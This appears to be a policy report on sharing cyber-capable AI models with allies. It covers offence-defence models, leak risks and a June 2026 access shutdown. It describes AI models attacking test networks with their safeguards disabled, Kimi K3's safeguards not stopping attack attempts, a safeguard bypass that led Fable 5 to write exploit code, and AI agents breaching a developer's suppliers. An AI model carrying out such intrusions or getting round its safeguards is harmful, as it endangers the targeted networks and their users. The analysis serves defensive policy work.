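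On this view, the same model could favour defence in Estonia, which has strong cyber specialists, and attack in a ministry that takes months to install a patch. AI may also change Slayton's cost comparison, because skilled labour made up most of the cost of both attack and defence. A model can replace much of a hacker's work, but it cannot easily supply knowledge that an Iranian engineer never wrote down. Attacks that steal data or shut down offices should therefore become cheaper sooner than attacks that break particular machines.

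Slayton also points out that attack and defence need nearly the same skills, and that attacking one's own systems is one of the best ways to protect them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) extends this to AI, arguing that defenders need agents that exploit flaws in the defenders' own systems, because tools that only detect flaws cannot predict how an attack will happen. If that is right, a donor cannot solve the problem by removing a model's ability to attack before sharing it.

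### How the balance can change as both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe model a race to find flaws in the defender's software. The software has N flaws. The attacker makes an effort A and the defender an effort D, and each unit of effort finds one flaw at random. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. The expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

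Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides make the same effort to find them. If each finds one, the attacker's expected number of zero-days is 0.9, since the two have probably found different flaws. If each finds five, the expected number peaks at 2.5. If each finds eight, it falls to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

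In this model, a better AI tool works like extra effort, so the effect of giving one to both sides depends on how many flaws they already find. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automation might favour attackers in the short term, but would clearly favour defenders in the long term if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

The model assumes the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Curl's maintainers receive overlapping reports, which suggests this is already happening with popular programs. But the model also counts a flaw as fixed once the defender finds it, which is far from true of most organisations.

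*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a less hopeful result with a model in which flaws queue until a defender deals with them. When AI makes both attack and defence four times as fast, the average number of open flaws stays the same. Faster attackers with the same number of open flaws to choose from would presumably succeed more often, so defenders may be worse off even if they speed up as much as attackers do.

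### When an attacker gives up

Varian ends the paper on system reliability with a contest between one defender and one attacker. The defender makes an effort x at a cost of c per unit and values a working system at v. The attacker makes an effort y at a cost of d per unit and gains w if the system fails. The probability P that the system works depends on the difference between their efforts. The defender receives

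vP(x − y) − cx

and the attacker receives

w[1 − P(x − y)] − dy

The defender adds protection until the next unit would raise P by only c/v. A first unit of attack is worthwhile only if it lowers P by more than d/w. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the defender would add protection past the point where attacking is worthwhile, so the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If c/v is larger, Varian concludes that the defender has to make its maximum effort while the attacker keeps attacking.

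The third state from the earlier example values a working system at 10 and has a cost of 5 per unit of effort. An attacker who would gain 10 has a cost of 4 per unit. The state's cost-to-value ratio is 0.5 and the attacker's is 0.4, so the attacker attacks. If a donor shares a tool that cuts the state's cost to 1, its ratio falls to 0.1 and the attacker gives up.

Now suppose that the tool leaks and cuts the attacker's cost by the same factor of five, to 0.8. The attacker's ratio falls to 0.08 and attacking pays again. Another way to write Varian's condition is

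c/d < v/w

A tool that cuts the attacker's and defender's costs in the same proportion leaves c/d unchanged, so after a complete leak the recipient is in the same position as before it received the tool. It ends up worse off only if the tool cuts the attacker's cost by a larger proportion than its own, which is what offence dominance means in this model. An ally that never received the tool does worse than the recipient, because the attacker's cost falls while its own stays the same.

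Varian's condition can make deterrence look easier than it is because it covers only the first unit of attack. The first units of protection are the most valuable, so an attacker may profit from removing all the protection even when a small attack would be unprofitable. If the tool cut the state's cost to 2 instead of 1, the state's ratio of 0.2 would still meet the condition. The state would then make an effort of 1.61, which an attacker could wipe out at a cost of 6.4 for a gain of 8. At a cost of 1, the state makes an effort of 2.30. Wiping that out costs 9.2 for a gain of 9, so the attacker stays away. A small improvement in an ally's defences may therefore not deter an attacker.

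### Tests of attack and defence

The theory cannot settle this question without evidence, and there are many arguments on both sides. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours offence and nine that it favours defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes the balance as uncertain. It notes that hospitals and power companies struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no agreed way to check that the tools are reliable, while attackers do not need to check.

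The best early evidence for defence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that searched widely used open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches without human help. Together, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws in the programs. The average cost was about $152 per task. The finalists agreed to publish their systems, so both allies and attackers can use them.

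Most later tests measured attack. Woodward and Rogoyski recount a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on how public models performed in a simulated attack on a company. Over 18 months, the best models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and the number of steps they finished rose nearly sixfold. They did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once.

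A joint test of Kimi K3 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed how much of this ability anyone would soon be able to download. CAISI (2026) published the results in July. One part used ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws mentioned earlier, in which a model must build an attack from each flaw and gains credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at cyber tasks.

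The other part was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the best closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

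AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two new OpenAI models broke into it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI offered to Ukraine's defenders in September, failed every time.

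Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also cautions that the testers had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. Even so, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

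The results on single exploits are more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 had scored 32 per cent in July. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model scored only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a specialist testing company, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not break into fully hardened ones. It was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, with average success of 52 per cent against 51.

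These tests show that attack has become much cheaper and more reliable since March 2026, but not that AI favours attack overall, because nobody tested a defender with an equally good model on the same networks. The AI Cyber Challenge and ENISA's review of 27 software projects show that defenders have also gained in finding and fixing flaws in code, but they did not test whether AI helps stop an intruder.

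### Why a watched network is harder to attack

The lack of defenders in these tests matters a great deal, as Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, shows with a simple model. A network has n layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions, and each fails to stop an attack with probability p. If attackers make N independent attempts, the probability that at least one gets through every layer is

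L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

With ten layers of defence that each fail 43 per cent of the time, five attempts have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a success. If AI allows a million times as many attempts, the defender needs only 17 more layers to keep the risk the same. The number of attempts must grow exponentially to offset a steady increase in the number of layers.

This helps defenders if the layers fail independently, but a clever attacker learns from each failure. In Lohn's second version, a layer stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, and the defender hopes to notice the attacker before the attacker gets through them all. If there are 15 layers, each takes about 20 attempts to beat, and the defender notices 5 per cent of attempts, the risk of a breach is under 5 per cent even with 100,000 separate attackers.

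A poorly staffed ally would notice far fewer attempts. If it noticed 1 per cent, each attacker would have about a 6 per cent chance of getting through unseen, and at least one of 100 attackers would almost certainly succeed. Doubling the share of attempts noticed from 5 to 10 per cent cuts the risk from about 5 per cent to roughly one in a hundred million. Lohn's figures are illustrative, but they suggest that models that read security alerts, which are also safer to share, may protect such an ally as much as models that find flaws.

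### The defender's window

The restrictions behind Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber give defenders a head start, or "defender's window". *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, Just Security's analysis of Mythos Preview's release, says the restriction "only buys time". In the past, attackers exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of known flaws, partly because writing an exploit took experts a long time. Just Security expects models like Mythos Preview to enable many more governments and criminal groups to write exploits.

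AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how long the window lasts before open-weight models catch up, by comparing two from 2026 with older closed models. GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

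Open-weight models have since repeated the sudden improvement that closed models made in the spring of 2026, which AISI had warned they might not do. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that this Chinese model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights from November, so the gap was about five months.

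Allies get a shorter head start than these dates suggest. An ally that received Mythos 5 in June and takes three months to patch a critical system had about two months to find flaws. An ally admitted in the autumn had almost no head start.

The heads of six cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries published a joint warning on 22 June 2026. According to the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), AI will improve defence over time but is already making attacks faster and more sophisticated, and major changes are months away, not years. The agencies mostly repeat old advice, that organisations should connect fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported software, control who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They also want defenders to use AI, but say that success will come from "getting the basics right", which fits the attacks on Albania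 and Viasat.

### The donor's decision

The donor's two questions give four cases, and the table shows a reasonable policy for each, assuming the recipient can act on what it gets.

| | Tool helps defence more | Tool helps attack more |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries lack an equivalent | Share under managed access, and quickly, because the advantage will not last | Keep the tool, but use it to find flaws for allies and send them the patches |
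| Adversaries have an equivalent | Share as widely as possible | Share with allies that can fix what they find, since withholding the tool no longer keeps it from attackers |

The policies in the bottom row are similar, which suggests that the adversary's capability matters more than the tool's bias. The argument is that once attackers have the capability, withholding it hurts only defenders. In Varian's contest, the attacker's cost d has already fallen, so sharing the tool can only lower the defender's cost c.

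Garfinkel and Dafoe's model makes it possible to test this for attackers with different abilities. Suppose an ally's software has ten flaws, its staff find three, and a shared tool would find two more. If the tool leaks, attackers also find two more. The table shows how many zero-days the attackers can expect and the leak probability above which sharing does the ally more harm than good.

| Flaws attackers find without the tool | Zero-days if the donor withholds it | If the donor shares it and it does not leak | If the donor shares it and it leaks | Highest acceptable probability of a leak |
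|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 per cent |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 80 per cent |
| 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Any |

If attackers are weak, the donor should share a tool only if a leak is unlikely. The ally gains from the tool against strong attackers even if it is certain to leak, and a leak gives attackers nothing if they already have the same tool. This supports the claim as far as the ally is concerned.

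The best reason to doubt the claim is that a leak also harms states that never received the tool. Suppose nine other states have similar software, and attackers can turn a leaked tool on all of them. In the middle row of the table, sharing saves the recipient 0.8 zero-days. A leak would add 1.0 to the recipient's total and 1.4 to each of the others', or 13.6 altogether. Sharing then reduces the group's total only if the probability of a leak is below about 6 per cent. Even against the strongest attackers in the table, the limit is only about 9 per cent.

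Attackers also differ in the tools they already have. China's intelligence services may have models that match the best American ones, while a ransomware gang has only what it can download or steal. A leaked model could therefore help some adversaries far more than others. The models that allies most want are the newest, which have no public equivalent for several months. A donor that reasons that attackers will catch up anyway could justify sharing every new model on the day of its release, which would give up those months of advantage altogether.

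Sharing with more states answers part of this objection. If all ten states in the example get the tool, each gains 0.8 zero-days' worth of protection and loses only 1.0 in a leak, so the acceptable probability of a leak returns to 80 per cent. Each state could then have about a 15 per cent chance of leaking, if the leaks are independent. But all ten would have to fix what they found, and the slow organisations that Murphy and Stone describe may not manage it.

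The claim therefore holds for capabilities that open-weight models have already matched. By December 2026 these included the ability to attack networks about as well as Mythos 5. Withholding a closed model of that class from an ally would do little to hinder attackers, so the donor's main concern should be whether the ally can use it. For newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, it still matters whether the tool favours attack or defence, because a leak could help many attackers who have nothing comparable. The donor can run such a model itself and send allies the patches until open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken four to seven months.

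Even then, an ally's rivals may not believe that it wants the model for defence. Slayton points out that gathering intelligence for defence looks the same as preparing an attack, because only the intent differs. A neighbour that distrusts the ally may seek similar tools from the other producer state. Patches for widely used software avoid this problem, since the neighbour can install them too.

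## How shared tools and findings leak

A thief who copies a model's weights keeps the whole tool permanently, while one who steals a user's password can use it only until the developer closes the account. The risk a donor takes therefore depends on which of the five forms of sharing it chooses.

Shared tools and findings can leak in seven main ways. Outsiders can steal an authorised user's account or open one under a false name. Contractors who work for the developer or a recipient can pass on their access. Insiders can sell what their employer trusted them with. Hackers can steal a model's weights from the machines that hold them. A rival company can put millions of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers. Someone can obtain a list of unfixed flaws. A published patch also shows everybody where the flaw was.

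| Form of sharing | What can leak | Usual routes | What the donor can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished patches | The location of the repaired flaw | Attackers compare the old and new versions | Nothing, but machines with the patch are safe from that flaw |
| Private reports of flaws | Unfixed flaws | Insiders, contractors, stolen email accounts | Speed up the repair |
| Tests by the donor's specialists | Weaknesses in the recipient's own systems | Insiders and contractors on both sides | Speed up the repair |
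| Managed access | Use of the model, its answers and the flaws it finds | Stolen or false accounts, contractors, copying from outputs | Close the account, but not recover what the user already has |
| Weights | The whole model | Insiders, theft from the recipient's machines | Nothing |

Some of this risk exists even if the donor shares nothing, because a thief can steal the weights or lists of flaws directly from the developer or through its contractors.

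### EternalBlue

The most damaging leak so far came from the United States itself. The NSA used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, to collect foreign intelligence for more than five years. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprinted Washington Post report, quotes a former employee who compared it to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw because they knew how much harm the tool could do if it leaked, but the agency kept the flaw secret.

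In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's tools. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published the NSA exploit EternalBlue. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, the ransomware WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to at least 150 countries, according to Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017). WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England. In June NotPetya also used EternalBlue, and it cost companies billions of dollars.

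No ally is known to have played a part in the loss. Former officials said the tools were identical to ones that Harold Martin, an American contractor, had allegedly taken from the NSA, but it was unclear how the Shadow Brokers got them. Allies suffered the consequences, while the attack did little damage in the United States, where the military and many other institutions had updated their most vulnerable software in the years since the NSA began using the tool.

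The Shadow Brokers published finished exploits that even a novice could use. Turning a description of a flaw into a working exploit would have taken time and skill. A donor can therefore reduce the harm from a leak by sending allies only a description of a flaw, once the software's maker has confirmed it. This precaution protects allies less than it did in 2017, because models can now write many exploits from a description or a patch.

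Using an exploit can also reveal it to others. A Chinese hacking group reportedly had a version of EternalBlue by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, probably because it had seen the original in use. A defender that only searches its own code for flaws does not run this risk.

Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles and called on governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling them. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, a former director, said that the agency already told the makers about roughly 90 per cent of the flaws it found. A government that uses a frontier model to find flaws for its allies will also have to choose whether to report the most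 useful ones or keep them secret, and its allies cannot check what it holds back.

### An insider and a contractor

The clearest recent case of an insider selling exploits involves a citizen of a US ally, Australia. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes how Peter Williams stole software from an American defence contractor over three years. The software included at least eight exploit components meant only for the US government and selected allies. Williams sold them to a Russian broker that advertises itself as a supplier to customers including the Russian government. CyberScoop reports that the broker paid millions of dollars and that a court sentenced Williams to more than seven years in prison.

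Uren (2025) notes that Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. That is a weak reason to distrust allies, because Williams took the exploits from an American company, and refusing to share anything with Australia would not have prevented the theft. American contractors have done similar damage, including Edward Snowden, who took a huge number of secret documents from the NSA in 2013.

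The first known leak of access to a restricted AI model also began with a contractor. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and a handful of people in a private Discord chat were using it the same day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, cites Bloomberg's report that one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location, a web address according to The Next Web, from Anthropic's past practices. It knew about those practices because hackers had earlier obtained data from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models.

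The group collects information about unreleased models. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group still had access when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, two weeks after it got in. It had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of effects beyond the contractor's systems.

None of Anthropic's roughly 50 partner organisations seems to have been at fault. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access, and that each organisation Anthropic added made a leak more likely. He also thought that China must already have gained access. That is a guess, but the worry is reasonable, because a spy service with access would not have demonstrated it to a journalist.

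### The October 2026 intrusion and the theft of weights

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's systems and report what they find. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents entered through ordinary sales, personnel and IT software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral says they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

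Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic also said Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

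Cathedral called this a warning to American companies, while Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the programme's rules. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who read Cathedral's draft report, said the findings were significant. He said that every company struggles with the risk from outside software, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

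The intrusion is evidence that Anthropic protects its model weights better than its payroll. But a startup carried it out as a test and says it kept its access to a minimum, so it doesn't show how far a state's intelligence service would have got with months to work. Internal messages would help such a service choose which employees to approach and which systems to attack next, much as the data from Mercor helped the Discord group.

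Rosen and Covino argue in *After Mythos* that most frontier developers' security leaves them vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. They want the US government to speed up standards for high-security data centres, and the NSA to help developers detect threats. They also want more research into confidential computing, which protects data even while a computer is processing it. If that technology matured, a donor might put a model in an ally's data centre without the ally's staff being able to copy it. Rosen and Covino propose a small pilot to test the feasibility and cost of such measures, so an ally can't rely on them yet.

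### Copying a model from its answers

A rival can copy much of what a model can do without having its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on a strong model's answers to a large number of carefully chosen questions. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* summarises evidence from Anthropic that three Chinese companies did this with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and hid their location through commercial proxy services.

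That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A single account would have been hard to tell from an ordinary customer's. Developers have a better chance of spotting such accounts if they share information, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began doing in early 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum.

Moonshot makes the Kimi models, whose newest version matched Mythos 5 in December. The exchanges it collected covered coding, computer use and multi-step reasoning, all of which help in finding flaws. It is unknown how much of Kimi's ability came from copying rather than from Moonshot's own work.

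Small allies add little to the risk of a model being copied, since three companies obtained 16 million exchanges from a commercial service open to millions of customers. A few dozen vetted ministries could not hide traffic on that scale. The risk from managed access is that a recipient's account might expose answers that the public version refuses to give. A few thousand of those could be more useful for copying the model than millions of ordinary ones.

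### Lists of flaws, and patches

A list of unfixed flaws is the easiest of these to steal, since it fits in an email and needs no expensive machines to use. Anthropic's list was long by May 2026 because maintainers had patched only a small part of the serious flaws Anthropic had confirmed. Intelligence agencies have lost such material before. Microsoft pointed out in 2017 that flaws stored by the CIA had turned up on WikiLeaks.

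The ministry in the earlier example, which could fix 20 flaws a month, had a list of 960 after a year. If the donor sent only the 20 most dangerous findings each month, the ministry would fix just as many flaws and have a far shorter list for a thief to steal. The donor would keep the other findings and would usually guard them better, though the NSA's record shows that it may not.

Releasing a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, and attackers act on that information quickly. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers hit 88 per cent of known flaws within two days. That figure presumably covers only the small share of flaws that attackers used at all. Even so, few organisations can expect as long as the 59 days between Microsoft's patch and the WannaCry attack, and many had not updated their computers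 even by then.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

If each of n recipients has a probability p of leaking a tool in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 per cent, the probability of a leak is about 10 per cent with 10 recipients, 33 per cent with 40 and 87 per cent with 200. Project Glasswing had roughly 40 recipients in its first group and 200 after its June expansion. A leak would be almost certain with the 2,000 organisations that use OpenAI's Daybreak.

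Nobody knows the value of p, and recipients are not equally risky. Suppose that 39 recipients each have a risk of 0.5 per cent and the fortieth has a risk of 20 per cent. The average is still about 1 per cent and the probability of a leak is still about a third. Leaving out the riskiest recipient cuts that probability to 18 per cent. If all 40 were equally risky, a donor would have to drop about half of them to achieve the same reduction. Choosing recipients well can therefore matter more than keeping their number low.

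A large company with thousands of users may be a riskier recipient than a poor state's ministry with five, even if the ministry's security is worse. The cases above involve the NSA, an American defence contractor and an AI developer's supplier, but they don't show that poorer allies are safe, because donors have rarely trusted those allies with such tools and a weak ally might not notice a theft.

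Leaks are not independent either. If all 40 recipients reached the model through one contractor, and that contractor were the only source of risk, the probability of a leak would be 1 per cent instead of 33, but a single breach would expose all 40. A more realistic case combines the recipients' separate risks with a 5 per cent chance that the developer or its suppliers leak the tool, regardless of who else has it. The total probability of a leak is then 5 per cent with no recipients, 14 per cent with 10, 36 per cent with 40 and 87 per cent with 200.

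Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that giving only a few defenders access to a model creates a high-value target. Attackers also link the recipients' risks, because a spy service that fails against one will try the next. The least protected recipient may therefore face far more attempts than average.

### What a leak costs

A leak does harm only until attackers would have had an equally good tool anyway. Its cost is roughly

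h × m

where h is the extra damage attackers do in a month with the tool and m is the number of months by which the leak brings their access forward. If h is $100 million, a leak six months before equivalent models become public costs $600 million, and one that happens a month before costs $100 million.

To combine this with the probability of a leak, let r be the group's monthly rate of leaks and T the donor's lead in months. The expected time for which attackers have the tool early is

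T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

The table gives the result for recipients that each have a 1 per cent yearly risk.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak within a year | Months of early use, 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 per cent | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 33 per cent | 0.15 | 0.56 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 87 per cent | 0.64 | 2.2 | 6.8 |

With 40 recipients and a six-month lead, the expected cost is 0.56 × $100 million, or $56 million. Doubling the lead to a year roughly quadruples the cost, because a leak has more time to happen and does harm for longer. EternalBlue had a long lead, since the flaw had stayed hidden from Microsoft for over five years and might have stayed hidden for many more.

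Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put the 2026 lead over Chinese models at three to seven months, and Rosen and Covino put it at seven to eight. Stamos, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, expected open-weight models to catch up in finding flaws within about six months of April, and they took roughly that long.

The calculation overstates the harm from a stolen account, because the developer can close it. If the developer notices the theft after two weeks, the expected early use for 40 recipients with a six-month lead falls from 0.56 months to about 0.1. A leaked list of flaws stays useful to attackers until the flaws are fixed, which may take more or less time than the model's lead lasts. Damage will vary from month to month, and is probably worst soon after the leak, before defenders adjust.

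### What safeguards stop, and what they cost a small state

Vetting works well against strangers with false names, such as those behind the 24,000 accounts, but badly against people with good references, such as Williams, a former intelligence officer who ran the business that made the exploits. Vetting also slows down small states, whose few specialists must fill in the forms, and a month of delay uses up a fifth of a five-month lead.

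A developer logs who is using its model and for what, so it can spot a stolen account or a campaign to copy the model. But when the developer is a foreign company, the logs also show it which code a ministry is worried about and what is wrong with that code. The logs are then another list of unfixed flaws, kept where the ministry cannot protect it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government's agreements with developers to protect data about flaws found in federal networks. An ally would need the same clause but has less power to insist on it.

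If the developer hosts the model, the weights stay off the recipient's machines, so a careless ally cannot lose them. A small state also saves money because it doesn't have to buy or guard machines to run it. But as with all managed access, the state depends on a foreign company.

Under staged disclosure, a donor tells the software's maker about a flaw first, then the operators of critical systems, and the public last. This limits how many people know about a flaw before it is fixed, but it disadvantages those told last, and small states have little claim to be told first. A hospital that learns of a flaw on the day the patch is released has no head start on attackers.

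Donors can also set security conditions, such as two-factor authentication, separate machines for sensitive work and a rule that staff report lost passwords within a day. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises organisations to hold their suppliers to the same expectations as themselves. The October intrusion suggests this is difficult in practice. Anthropic could disable the affected software until the suppliers had fixed it, but a small ministry that depends on one payroll system could not easily do that.

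Security conditions on sharing exclude the allies with the weakest defences unless the donor pays for them to comply. Paying is often worthwhile because two-factor authentication and better-guarded accounts also protect the ally's other systems. In the example of the careless recipient, cutting its risk of a leak from 20 to 0.5 per cent would protect the group almost as much as excluding it.

### Fewer recipients or earlier sharing

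People draw opposite conclusions from these leaks. One is that a donor should keep the group small. Lindner's remark about the Discord group and the first calculation both support this. The US government seems to have agreed for a time, since Just Security reported that the Trump administration was resisting Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing.

The other conclusion is that donors should share early because their lead is short. Mythos Preview leaked on its first day, when only a small group of partners had access, so restriction had already partly failed. Within weeks OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which scored close to Mythos Preview on cyber tests and gave thieves a second company to target. According to The Next Web, Google confirmed in May that a criminal had used an AI model to find a previously unknown flaw and exploit it to bypass two-factor authentication. Just Security argues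 that the United States should give allies meaningful access to defensive AI, because governments without it will face attackers who have it.

The two calculations together can compare these positions for a single ally. Suppose that 40 recipients already have a tool, the lead is six months and the donor is considering one more ally with a 1 per cent yearly risk of leaking it. Admitting the ally adds about 0.013 months, or ten hours, to the expected time attackers have the tool early, and gives the ally six months of use. Total harm falls if each month of access spares the ally more than about 1/450 of the harm a leak would do worldwide in a month.

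If 190 states split the damage from a leak equally, the ally would have to prevent damage equal to about 40 per cent of its own share for sharing defences with it to be worthwhile. A state with good administrators might well do that. If the yearly risk of a leak were 5 per cent, the ally would have to prevent more than twice its share, which is much less likely. An ally that cannot install fixes would prevent almost no damage, so even a small risk of a leak would outweigh the benefit.

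A donor can compromise with riskier allies by delaying their access. If it admits an ally when two months of the lead remain, the added harm from a leak falls by almost nine-tenths, but the ally loses two-thirds of its time with the tool.

The case for sharing with only a small group is strongest for the weights of the newest models, because the donor can't cut off a thief's access to stolen weights by closing an account. That case no longer holds once anyone can download a similar model, because a thief then has no reason to steal the weights.

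## Withdrawal of access and proposals for dependable terms

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off an ally as easily as it can cut off a thief. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two best models, including allied governments that had begun to use them for defence. Allies have since looked for terms of access that would remain in force after another such order.

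### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of the flaws.

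Amazon's warning reached the White House. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

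The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's case as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described it. He said the bypass gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. This is a company's test of its own product, but if the result is right, the shutdown took nothing from attackers that they could not get elsewhere.

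On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter. It exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. In practice the model went back to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The approval did not cover ENISA, which had secured access to Mythos 5 only earlier that month.

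Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when its other American and foreign partners could use Mythos 5 again, so allied defenders waited longest for the version most useful to them.

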